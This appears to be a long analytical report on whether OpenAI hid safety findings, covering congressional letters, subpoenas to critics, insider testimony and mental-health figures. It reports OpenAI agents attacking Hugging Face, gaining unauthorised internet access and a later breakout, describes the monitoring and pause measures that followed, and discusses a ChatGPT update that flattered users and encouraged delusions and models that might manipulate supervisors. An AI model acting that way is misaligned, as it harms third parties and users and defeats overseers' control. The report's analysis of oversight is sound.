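As written, these changes fairly answer the charge that OpenAI restricted speech, and a committee with a veto strengthens a process that critics called weak. But they can't repair anything that happened earlier, and a hotline that opened in 2024 is not evidence that anyone approved the GPT-4 tests in India in 2022. Reports to the hotline also go only to OpenAI, even if they allege that the company hid a finding.

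### Questions from Congress

On 22 July 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman about safety and the treatment of employees. They first asked whether OpenAI would honour its pledge to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). Kwon replied nine days later. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he wrote that OpenAI would keep the promise, which he described as covering safety-related research over multiple years. He also said it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they bound both sides.

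Kwon's description of the pledge was broader than the original. ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* points out that OpenAI made the promise when it announced Superalignment, a team focused on existential risk. "Safety-related research" could also include teaching a chatbot to refuse offensive requests, which OpenAI's products would need anyway. So the reply did not answer the allegation that the company had broken its commitment to that team.

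On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked OpenAI for the details behind Kwon's assurances. They asked how many reports the hotline had received and whether OpenAI had punished anyone who used it. They also requested a list of every time a product had bypassed safety protocols and a chart showing who could veto a release. Kwon had cited the employee handbook, so they asked whether it or an employment agreement would prevail if the two conflicted. The handbook's protections for whistleblowers would be worth little if a contract overrode them. No public reply from OpenAI is known, though it may have answered privately.

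In 2026, House members asked OpenAI to release the logs of the Hugging Face attack and answer a list of questions, according to a letter from Representative Casar's office. OpenAI replied on 31 August. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had pointed him to a conference talk, its blog post and reports by outside investigators, all already public. A week later, Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about new evidence that the agents' campaign had been larger than OpenAI first disclosed, and about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing.

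The entries for 2026 follow Casar's account of OpenAI's reply.

| Asked in | Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Will it honour the 20% pledge? | Yes, for safety-related research |
| August 2024 | How many hotline reports reached the board? | None made public |
| August 2024 | When has a product bypassed safety protocols? | None made public |
| August 2026 | Will it release the logs of the attack? | It did not release them |
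| August 2026 | How often have models gained unauthorised internet access? | It acknowledged earlier activity but gave no count |
| August 2026 | What risk level did the models have, who set it, and when? | None |

OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold some of this, such as protecting people who used the hotline or keeping attackers from learning about its systems. But most of the open questions are about numbers, dates and names, which an outsider would need to tell a withheld finding from a weak process.

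### Treating the charge as a disagreement

When the right-to-warn letter appeared, an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology", as Platformer reported. She also defended the company's "scientific approach to addressing risk".

This is a sensible response to a difference in expectations, since informed people disagree widely about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. OpenAI also tolerated some dissent. Kwon later recalled that during the debate over SB 1047 the company told staff they could express their own views on regulation, and fifteen of them signed the statement supporting the bill.

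The right-to-warn signatories, however, wanted to be able to tell outsiders what they knew; they had not asked OpenAI to agree with them about the danger. Outsiders are at a disadvantage in a debate about risk when only insiders have the test results.

### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025 OpenAI began to investigate who was behind some of its opponents. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of the company had received subpoenas for documents as part of its court battle with Musk. The groups called the demands overly broad and a form of intimidation. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, said a sheriff's deputy brought his subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had campaigned for SB 53.

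OpenAI does not deny sending the subpoenas. According to The Decoder, Kwon said Encode had sided with Musk early on and OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said it was standard procedure for a sheriff to serve them. He denied that the subpoenas had anything to do with opposing SB 53, and said OpenAI had only submitted comments on how to align the bill with other standards.

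Kwon published the nine requests sent to Encode, and *OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger thezvi that is very hostile to the company, reproduces them. They support Kwon's explanation only in part. Most concern Musk, Meta or possible attempts to buy OpenAI, which are understandable questions from a company that Musk was suing. But OpenAI also demanded all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI. Kwon answered that "all" is standard wording, which lawyers for the two sides then negotiate down. OpenAI's lawyers may have seen it that way. Calvin said that Encode, which had three full-time staff, formally objected to handing over its private communications and never got a reply.

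OpenAI's demand to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another critical group, is harder to explain. Johnston said that neither he nor his organisation had taken part in Musk's case. Kwon replied that the group had campaigned for Musk's side on the restructuring and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI about any money from Musk, but that the company had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

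A former OpenAI employee who had talked to Johnston in confidence would have had reason to worry. The subpoenas could therefore have discouraged the same people whom the exit agreements had once kept quiet, even if the lawyers were thinking only of Musk. Helen Toner called some of OpenAI's work, such as its system cards, "great", but criticized the "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

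Asking about motives is fair when a claim depends on the word of the person making it, as Todor Markov's view of Altman's honesty does. Motives matter much less when OpenAI has confirmed the facts. For example, it has confirmed that GPT-4o's tests took a week, and that is true regardless of who funds Encode.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's public position on the pace of development changed sharply in 2026. In 2023, Altman dismissed an open letter calling for a pause as "missing most technical nuance" (Park, *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development*). By the end of July 2026, he was telling reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown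 in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

The company also slowed some of its work. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It checked each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

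OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power this work needs, and said that the tighter security had cost it a great deal and delayed its research. A company that accepts such expense and delay is more believable than one that only issues a statement, although eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that the pause was narrower than the word implies.

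OpenAI can cite its model Astra as some evidence that its risk policy affects what it does. On 7 August, while Astra was in development, the company determined that it might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to work on the model, and eleven days later a significant share of that work was still paused because it did not yet meet them. The company began releasing Astra in early September, Fortune (2026) reported.

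That month Pachocki wrote that the need for AI defences against other AI must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also argued that no lab should keep scaling up at maximum speed (TNW, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). He and Altman have proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary, The Decoder reports. But OpenAI was still accelerating in at least one respect, as it said in the same weekend's posts that its AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked.

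OpenAI went further on openness in *Research acceleration* (2026) than it had in 2024. It said that transparency about specific risks and incidents was "necessary, but not sufficient", and that the public also needed to understand how the most capable systems were developing inside the labs. The right-to-warn signatories had argued something similar, but they wanted employees to be free to provide that information, while OpenAI proposed to provide it itself.

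By early October, OpenAI had also cancelled the release of its latest model because of safety problems found in testing, which is the best evidence that its process works.

The August pause is better evidence for the critics. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its agents had attacked another company, which is the sequence David Robinson objects to. A defender of iterative deployment could reply that the policy is meant to work this way, with failures leading to a pause and better safeguards. Both descriptions are accurate, and the pause doesn't show whether anyone should rely on learning this way. The later breakout came after the security improvements, which suggests that OpenAI had not learned enough from the first.

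The critics who complained of weak process and too few resources therefore have good grounds to say they were right, and OpenAI has some grounds to say it responded well. Its reforms are much weaker evidence that it withheld a finding, because OpenAI would probably have paused its training after the attack whether its managers had ignored a warning or nobody had foreseen the danger.

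## The view that insider warnings are weak or misdirected evidence

OpenAI has doubted its former employees, and outside commentators have criticized insiders who warn about AI as unrepresentative, out of touch or unable to support their most serious claims. Some of this criticism is fair, but it weakens the insiders' predictions much more than their accounts of what they saw.

### People who leave and people who stay

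More than 700 OpenAI employees backed Altman's return in November 2023. Seven months later, in a piece about the right-to-warn letter, Casey Newton of Platformer wrote that most staff seemed content under the new regime and that jobs at the company were still highly sought after. He had seen the same pattern at Meta and Google, where idealists hired to build safeguards gradually lost their funding and a few went public.

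People who resign in protest are usually more worried than the colleagues who stay, so their number is a poor measure of opinion inside a company. Ten people speaking out from a staff of 1,000 could mean that 100 employees are worried and one in ten of them is willing to say so, or that 500 are worried and only one in fifty is willing.

But the 700 weren't voting on safety, and Newton himself pointed out that the more conventional company they preferred would make their equity worth millions of dollars. Some people who stayed have since said much the same as those who left. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two Anthropic team leads publicly supported Jacob Coxon when he resigned from the company in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within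 a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

If Marks is right, the absence of senior people among those warning would make the warnings stronger, though he was giving a personal impression. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, who was less certain. Hours before Coxon's announcement, Clark wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure.

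These employees also chose to speak, so their posts don't show how common the worry is. That hardly matters for a claim about a particular event. If an engineer accurately describes a test that her managers skipped, her account is still true even though 700 colleagues liked their boss.

### A shared outlook

Many of the insiders who speak out know one another and feared advanced AI before they had inside access. Saunders worked under Leike, and four people who signed the right-to-warn letter by name also signed the brief on OpenAI's restructuring. In that brief, the former employees said that OpenAI had recruited people who were already worried about safety. Warnings from people who have discussed the same fears for years are weaker evidence than the same number of warnings from people who reached their conclusions separately.

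In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI research, argued that people at the labs, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their understanding of technical progress. He also thought that researchers who had bet on AI early and been right repeatedly had come to trust their next prediction too much.

That prediction is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems, until progress becomes too fast for people to monitor. Lambert expects much smaller gains. People still have to build the models and allocate an organisation's resources, and he thinks AI's superhuman skill at mathematics and programming comes with massive limits on intuition and creativity. He calls his alternative "lossy self-improvement".

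This is a good reason not to count every signature as a separate piece of evidence. But Lambert also concedes that the early believers forecast AI's abilities better than he could have, and he considers Coxon sincere. The critics don't all share the same fear, either. Entrepreneur's *Researchers Leave OpenAI, Anthropic With Dire Warnings* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Coxon specialised in training new models, not in safety.

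The fact that former employees held their views before taking the job is also a weak reason to doubt their accounts of what happened there. A safety inspector who already believes that accidents can happen may notice a blocked exit because of that belief.

### Rivals, equity and the oath

Jason Kwon defended OpenAI's subpoenas as a search for its critics' ties to competitors. He was talking about outside groups, but one could also ask whether former staff have an interest in criticizing the company. Leike left for Anthropic, which benefits if OpenAI looks careless. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI and gets more attention when people are worried.

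The people who stay have interests too. Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a stock market listing as early as mid-October 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own, according to Nolan. Staff with equity have a reason to keep quiet before a sale. If we discount what Leike said about OpenAI because of his job at Anthropic, we should also discount the OpenAI staff's support for Altman because of their equity.

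Some speakers also took risks that are hard to explain by self-interest. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his equity. According to the transcript published by Hendrix, Saunders told the Senate that he too would have lost all his equity unless he signed a non-disparagement agreement and kept its existence secret. Coxon left the AI industry and criticised both of his former employers, so his warnings are hard to read as advertising for either.

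Giving up money to speak out shows that a former employee is sincere, but not that the warning is correct. People have given up more than money for mistaken beliefs. Testimony under oath has a similar limit, because a witness can be prosecuted for inventing an event but not for sincerely predicting a disaster that never comes.

A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have only the speaker's word, and very little once they can check the claim against a contract, an access log or a second witness. The exit agreements, for example, would still have existed if Anthropic had paid someone to reveal them.

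### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

Newton argued against speculation in the same article. He thought people who signed such letters failed to connect their general alarm to the products and policies of the companies they worked for. He called predictions about superintelligence untestable for now, and wrote that the harms of language models had so far been more funny than terrifying. That remark is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face. The attack supports warnings that AI agents will do harmful things nobody asked for, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

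Insiders' estimates differ widely. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, Financial Express reported. Hubinger put it at more than 10% within a decade. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from AI, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control. The survey set no deadline, so Hubinger's number is more alarming, but people without his access had already given similar figures. If inside knowledge settled how large the risk is, insiders would agree more with one another and less with outsiders.

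Waiting won't help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance within three years and another gives it 1%. The first therefore gives a 90% chance of no catastrophe and the second 99%, so three years without one would only slightly favour the second. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but everyone wants to avoid one.

Insiders can also change their minds quickly. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, reports that until late 2024 most of the AI industry expected gains from ever-larger models to continue for the foreseeable future. Then the press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models, and many insiders, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, started to say something different. The episode shows that a confident consensus inside the industry is weak evidence. It doesn't show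 that progress was ending, since AI has advanced a great deal since then.

Toner conceded in her Senate testimony that experts "disagree wildly" about the future of AI and that no good neutral method exists for deciding between them. But unlike the sceptics, she thought it wholly inadequate to wait and see, because companies were already building and releasing AI systems that affected the lives of hundreds of millions of people.

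Her reply works as an argument for precaution, which doesn't require believing a particular number. Lambert thinks estimates of annihilation are useless and complete extinction is too unlikely to discuss, but even he wants a debate about biological risks and AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure. He calls it harmful to dismiss the whole subject because no such disaster has happened yet.

### Margaret Mitchell's different complaint

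Mitchell, the former Google researcher on the 2024 Senate panel, disagreed with her fellow witnesses about what to focus on, but did not question their honesty or motives. In her written statement, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, she concentrated on how companies choose data, reward their staff and think ahead, and did not single out AGI.

Mitchell's concern began with her own work in 2015, when she showed an AI system a series of photographs of a huge explosion at an oil depot that had injured dozens of people. The system, which had learned from data full of cheerful remarks, commented on how great the explosion was. She concluded that AI developers were overlooking the harm their systems could do once people used them.

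She wrote that the industry had no standard practice for measuring training data and no mature science of how that data affects a model's behaviour. She wanted researchers to run controlled tests of which data leads to which behaviour, and to repeat them as models grow. Researchers could then anticipate when a model might expose private information, discriminate or produce sexual images of people without their consent.

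Mitchell applied the same reasoning to existential harm. She gave the example of a model that activates weapons while generating false claims that it has not, and thought such cases were most likely when the training data contained something similar. She acknowledged the dispute over whether present harms or long-term existential risk should come first, but wrote that "the solutions are largely the same". It would therefore be wrong to cite what she told the senators as evidence against worrying about catastrophe.

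She was impatient with companies that say they "cannot predict" how AI will behave and must therefore release it to find out, which is close to OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment. She thought some people were better at foresight than others, but that companies could teach it, and she had designed a chart for doing so. Developers list the people who will use a system or be affected by it, both intended and unintended, and pair them with the intended and unintended situations in which it might be used. Where the users or the situations are unintended, developers should look for harm before release.

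At Google, she wrote, promotions and raises pushed staff to launch as much as possible, which made foresight hard to fit in. She and her colleagues responded by turning responsible practice into something staff could launch. They introduced model cards, documents that set out what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. She asked Congress to fund the missing research and to require companies to document foreseeable risks before they develop large systems. She also wanted stronger support for whistleblowers. As far as she could tell, existing protections were "virtually meaningless" because a company can easily retaliate and claim it was doing something else.

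Mitchell's faith in data analysis is open to question. In the same hearing, Saunders said that developers train AI systems by rewarding them when they appear to do the right thing, and that future systems might find new ways to manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour. A model could learn this from the rewards even if nothing like it appeared in the original data. Mitchell noted that researchers disagree about whether models can produce things unlike anything in their data. If they can, her tests would miss part of the danger that worried Saunders.

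However, Mitchell sided with the OpenAI critics on how companies treat safety staff, agreeing with Leike's resignation posts when Blumenthal read them out. According to Hendrix, she said that companies can tell senators they have safety teams, but that these people are usually "left out of the room" when the company makes critical decisions. She told the same hearing that the pursuit of AGI might be "inherently problematic". Because she doesn't share the outlook of Leike's old team, her agreement is better evidence than another signature from that team would be.

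### Report, judgement and forecast

Insiders make reports of what happened, judgements about whether it was good enough, and forecasts of what will happen next. Working inside a company helps with some of these more than others. Saunders made one of each in his written testimony.

He reported that, for long periods, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers "bypass access controls" and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems. His inside access matters a great deal here, because hardly anyone outside the company could have known this. He was testifying under oath about systems he worked with, and OpenAI could use its own records to disprove his claim if it were wrong. But the claim is partly inference. He was an alignment researcher, not a security specialist, and "hundreds" may be his estimate of how many colleagues had similar access.

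His statement that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" was a judgement, and his inside access gives it only limited support. He could see how decisions about launches and testing unfolded, which an outsider could not. But he also needed a standard for how much rigour is enough, and working at OpenAI doesn't supply one. An aviation safety engineer who was given the dates, the tests and the objections might judge the matter as well as he could. He gave the senators few of those details, so they had to rely largely on his opinion.

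Saunders said that someone could plausibly build AGI "in as little as three years". An employee may see unreleased models and research results months before the public does, which should help with predictions about the next release but helps much less with predictions three years ahead. Just before giving this forecast, he cited as evidence OpenAI's new o1 model, which he said had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal, and had done better than he had after years of training in high school. OpenAI had already announced the model, and any reader of the announcement could have made the same forecast, so his former job adds very little to it. The three years end in September 2027, but he only called AGI by then plausible, so he won't have been proved wrong if nobody has built it.

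One sentence can combine a report about colleagues with a forecast about AI. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", Coxon wrote, adding that it could happen by the end of the decade (as quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026)). Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues believe. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that they believe it, and Lambert accepts that a substantial group of lab employees hold similar views, though perhaps not a majority. But their belief is a forecast, and Coxon's years at two labs do little to show that it is correct.

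Readers can easily mistake an employee's personal forecast for a company's warning. Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% as his personal view, and added that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about a future superintelligence. A few weeks later, Financial Express attributed what appears to be the same figure to Anthropic.

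## Were findings hidden, or were they never made?

Former insiders are most useful when they report what happened at work, but hardly any of them report that a company got a damaging result and hid it. The table sorts twelve specific claims from the 2024 letters, the Senate testimony and the 2025 court filing by the kinds of allegation set out at the start. The sorting is this report's own judgement, and the people who made the claims might disagree with parts of it.

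| Claim | Who made it | Kind of allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreements stop employees from telling outsiders about risks | Right-to-warn signatories | Restriction on speech |
| Departing staff would lose their equity unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement and kept it secret | Saunders | Restriction on speech |
| Altman lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements | Markov | Restriction on speech |
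| OpenAI put deployment ahead of rigour when it tested for dangerous capabilities | Saunders | Weak process |
| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 while OpenAI said it took security seriously | Saunders | Weak process |
| Superalignment's leaders struggled to get the resources they needed | Saunders | Weak process |
| Microsoft launched GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval | Toner | Weak process |
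| OpenAI launched GPT-4o amid concerns inside the company that it could not fully carry out its safety commitments | Toner | Weak process |
| Many insiders expect AGI within 10 or 20 years, while policymakers often treat it as fantasy | Toner | Difference in expectations |
| Many people at OpenAI talked of a possible catastrophic danger within a few years | Saunders | Difference in expectations |
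| Giving up nonprofit control would betray the mission for which OpenAI recruited its staff | Twelve former employees | Broken commitment |
| OpenAI claimed "strict internal security controls" despite a major breach | Saunders and Kokotajlo | Withheld finding |

By this count, five of the twelve claims are about weak process, three about restricted speech, two about differing expectations, one about a broken commitment and one about a withheld finding. A different selection of twelve would give different totals. None of these is a claim that a company hid a dangerous ability testers had found in a model, and the one about a withheld finding concerns a break-in.

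Two of the classifications are debatable. One is Saunders's claim that security holes left GPT-4 open to theft. It would be a withheld finding if a manager who knew about the holes had approved OpenAI's public statements on security, but Saunders didn't say who knew, so it stays under weak process. A company has good reason not to disclose a security hole before fixing it, but that doesn't justify reassuring people in the meantime.

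Markov alleged an outright lie, which sounds more like concealment than anything Saunders said, but the alleged lie was told to employees and concerned a contract. Counting both claims as withheld findings would raise the number of such findings to three out of twelve.

### The break-in of 2023

OpenAI kept a 2023 break-in from the public. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, states that a hacker got into the company's internal messaging in early 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed its latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

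OpenAI executives told the staff about the break-in at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. They also told the board, but not the public or the FBI, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. Two people familiar with the incident said the executives saw no reason to go public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. The executives also took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to a foreign state. The public learned of the break-in only in July 2024, when a newspaper reported it.

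These dates show that OpenAI's executives already knew about the break-in when Altman assured senators of the company's strict security controls in May 2023, a month after the staff meeting. Saunders and Kokotajlo had not settled whether they knew in their letter on SB 1047. The newspaper did not say which executives knew, but it would be surprising if Altman had not been among them. His assurance was not necessarily false, because the hacker never reached the models. Still, senators would have wanted to know that someone had stolen details of the company's designs a few months earlier.

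Whether customers lost anything is a test for an ordinary data breach, but OpenAI was telling Congress that its technology might one day do great harm to the world, so the theft of its designs was a matter of public interest. The executives did have an argument that the theft was harmless. The Star notes that studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found AI not significantly more dangerous than a search engine, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in 2024 that the theft of her own company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful. But by not calling the FBI, the executives gave up one way of checking whether they were right about the hacker.

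After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. His job was to help ensure that future AI did not cause serious harm. The memo makes Saunders's testimony more troubling because it means directors had a written warning about security while he still worked there. But the press reported the memo's conclusion without its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it mentioned the vulnerabilities Saunders described.

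OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company accused him of leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI appreciated those concerns but disagreed with many of his later claims. Matt Knight, the head of security, said the company began investing in security years before ChatGPT. Neither reply explains why OpenAI said nothing about the break-in for 15 months.

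OpenAI told its whole staff about the break-in, and the details still took 15 months to reach the press. A test result known to five people could stay secret for much longer, which weakens the common argument against the critics that a hidden result would have leaked by now.

### Tom Cunningham and the economic research

Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, complained about the company's research on the economy, but nobody has publicly named a result that it held back. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* cites sources of the magazine WIRED who said that his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of his team had left in recent months. Landymore's *Closed Book* relays WIRED's report, based on four sources, that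 OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work that suggests AI could be bad for the economy.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems. That is a reasonable aim for a business, but it doesn't address the complaint, because a researcher can correctly find that AI is destroying some kind of job without having a solution to offer.

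The economists' case is best classed as a restriction on speech. It would count as a withheld finding if someone came forward with a finished draft containing an unwelcome number and a message refusing permission to publish it. If managers only discouraged economists from starting studies that might produce unwelcome results, there may be no finding to withhold.

Miles Brundage made a milder complaint under his own name. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he left the company in 2024 partly "to have more freedom to publish". In the same post he called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. His account supports the view that publishing from inside was difficult, but he did not say the company had hidden anything.

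OpenAI still supports economic research. Cunningham co-authored a study there of how people use ChatGPT, according to his staff page at METR, the research group he has since joined. In 2026 OpenAI invited outside economists to propose studies of AI's effects, with applications open until 5 July. It said it would judge proposals partly by their "fit with Exchange priorities", so it has a say in which questions the economists study. The programme would be a good answer to Cunningham's criticism if they could publish unfavourable findings without the company's approval.

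### Steven Adler and the mental health figures

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI and signed the brief on its restructuring, asked the company for figures it may never have collected. On 14 October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Fortune (2025) reported that when people objected, he called the change "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults" and said it did not mean backing away from mental health safeguards.

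Adler replied in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted in edited form as *Moral hazard*. He doubted Altman's claim because Altman gave so little evidence for it, and he wanted OpenAI to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other kinds of safety data regularly.

The essay contains one finding from inside OpenAI. In 2021 Adler's team discovered that a customer's role-playing game was using OpenAI's technology to produce sexual stories, some involving children. By one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. OpenAI responded by banning erotic uses of its models, and Adler does not accuse the company of hiding the analysis.

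OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of distress. OpenAI also tested an updated GPT-5 against the version released that August, using more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The last two columns give the share of answers that met OpenAI's own standards.

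| Possible sign | Users in a given week | August GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (explicit signs) | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

Out of every 100 million weekly users, about 70,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 150,000 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. The test scores look worse than everyday performance because OpenAI picked conversations likely to go wrong. The company dated the updated model 3 October, so Altman probably had some of these results when he spoke on 14 October.

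Adler objected that OpenAI had left out the historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved. He was only partly right, because the company did compare old and new models and estimated that bad responses had become 65% to 80% less common. But it did not say how many users had been in distress six months earlier, so readers could not tell from the published figures whether that number was growing, even if ChatGPT was answering distressed people better.

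No evidence shows that OpenAI had the earlier numbers and withheld them. It called its estimates an "initial analysis", and it was only then adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests. It also warned that later measurements might not be comparable, which would make it hard to see the trend Adler wanted, even in quarterly reports.

The estimates may be too low. Mental health professionals interviewed by The New York Times thought so, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, partly because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Someone whom ChatGPT gradually persuades of something false might not show the signs of psychosis or mania that OpenAI counted. But an estimate can be too low without anyone hiding anything, and OpenAI said openly that its figures could change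 materially.

In March 2025, OpenAI published an unwelcome finding about ChatGPT, though it was slow to act on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that the company had never studied users' emotional attachment until 2024, when its safety researchers worked with a group at MIT. The researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers also suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and nothing came of the idea for months.

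An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 is an even clearer case of a finding that nobody made. The new version flattered users and encouraged their delusions, and OpenAI soon withdrew it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company admitting that it had discussed this risk "for a while" but had no test for it before release. According to OpenAI's account of the episode, its usual checks included trials with a small number of users, judged partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users may well give a thumbs up to a model that flatters them. Adler concluded that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and so did not know how the model was behaving. He later wrote that the missing test would have cost less than $10 in computing power.

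### Why the difference matters

A company can hide a result only if it knows about it, so an accuser can look for a dated test log or email and compare it with a later public statement that omits the result, much as former Meta employees did with internal research. If a weak process kept the company from finding the result, the only evidence may be a test missing from the list, a schedule that was too short, or an admission like the one OpenAI made about flattery.

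Hidden findings and findings that were never made also need different laws. A duty to publish test results would expose hidden ones, but it would not have helped with flattery in April 2025, because OpenAI had no result to publish. Someone would have had to require the test. Saunders asked the Senate for both outside testing, before and after release, and an obligation to share the results. Whistleblower protection is more useful against concealment, since an employee can't reveal a result that nobody obtained, though she can report that her managers skipped a test if she knows one was possible. Toner told the senators that there were no agreed scientific methods for assessing the risks AI systems pose, so some findings are missing because nobody knows how to make them.

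### Avoiding a test on purpose

A company might have no finding to hide because it chose not to run a test whose answer it feared. A duty to publish can encourage this if the company chooses its own tests. Suppose a lab thinks a $10,000 test has a one-in-five chance of producing a result it must publish, and that the publicity would cost it $5 million in sales. The expected cost of running the test is then about $1 million. The lab might still run it to avoid a much more expensive accident later, but a manager with a launch next month may not think that far ahead.

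David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, told the senators about a related incentive, according to the transcript Hendrix published. He said people in at least two of the biggest technology companies compare regulators to a bear that eats the slowest runner, so a company only has to look better than some competitor. A lab that tests more than its rivals and publishes what it finds may look worse than they do, even if its models are safer.

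The law can also discourage people from looking for problems. Margaret Mitchell told the same hearing that she had developed methods for finding problematic material in training data, but that there was little interest in them. She added that searching for images of child sexual abuse probably breaks several laws. Senator Blumenthal pointed out that researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had nevertheless found thousands of known images of this kind in training datasets. A developer that had never searched its data could truthfully have said it knew of no such images.

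From the outside, avoidance looks the same as carelessness. The $10 price of a flattery test makes cost a poor excuse, but it doesn't tell us whether OpenAI forgot the test or preferred not to know. Better evidence would be:

- a written proposal for a test, with a refusal that mentions how the result would look (a refusal for lack of time or staff would suggest a weak process)
- a test that managers stopped after bad early results
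- a group of tests that ended soon after the company became obliged to publish them
- legal advice to keep certain results out of writing.

None of the twelve claims in the table comes with evidence of this kind. A law could make avoidance harder by fixing the list of tests in advance and having outsiders run them. Requiring companies to publish the tests they considered and rejected would also help.

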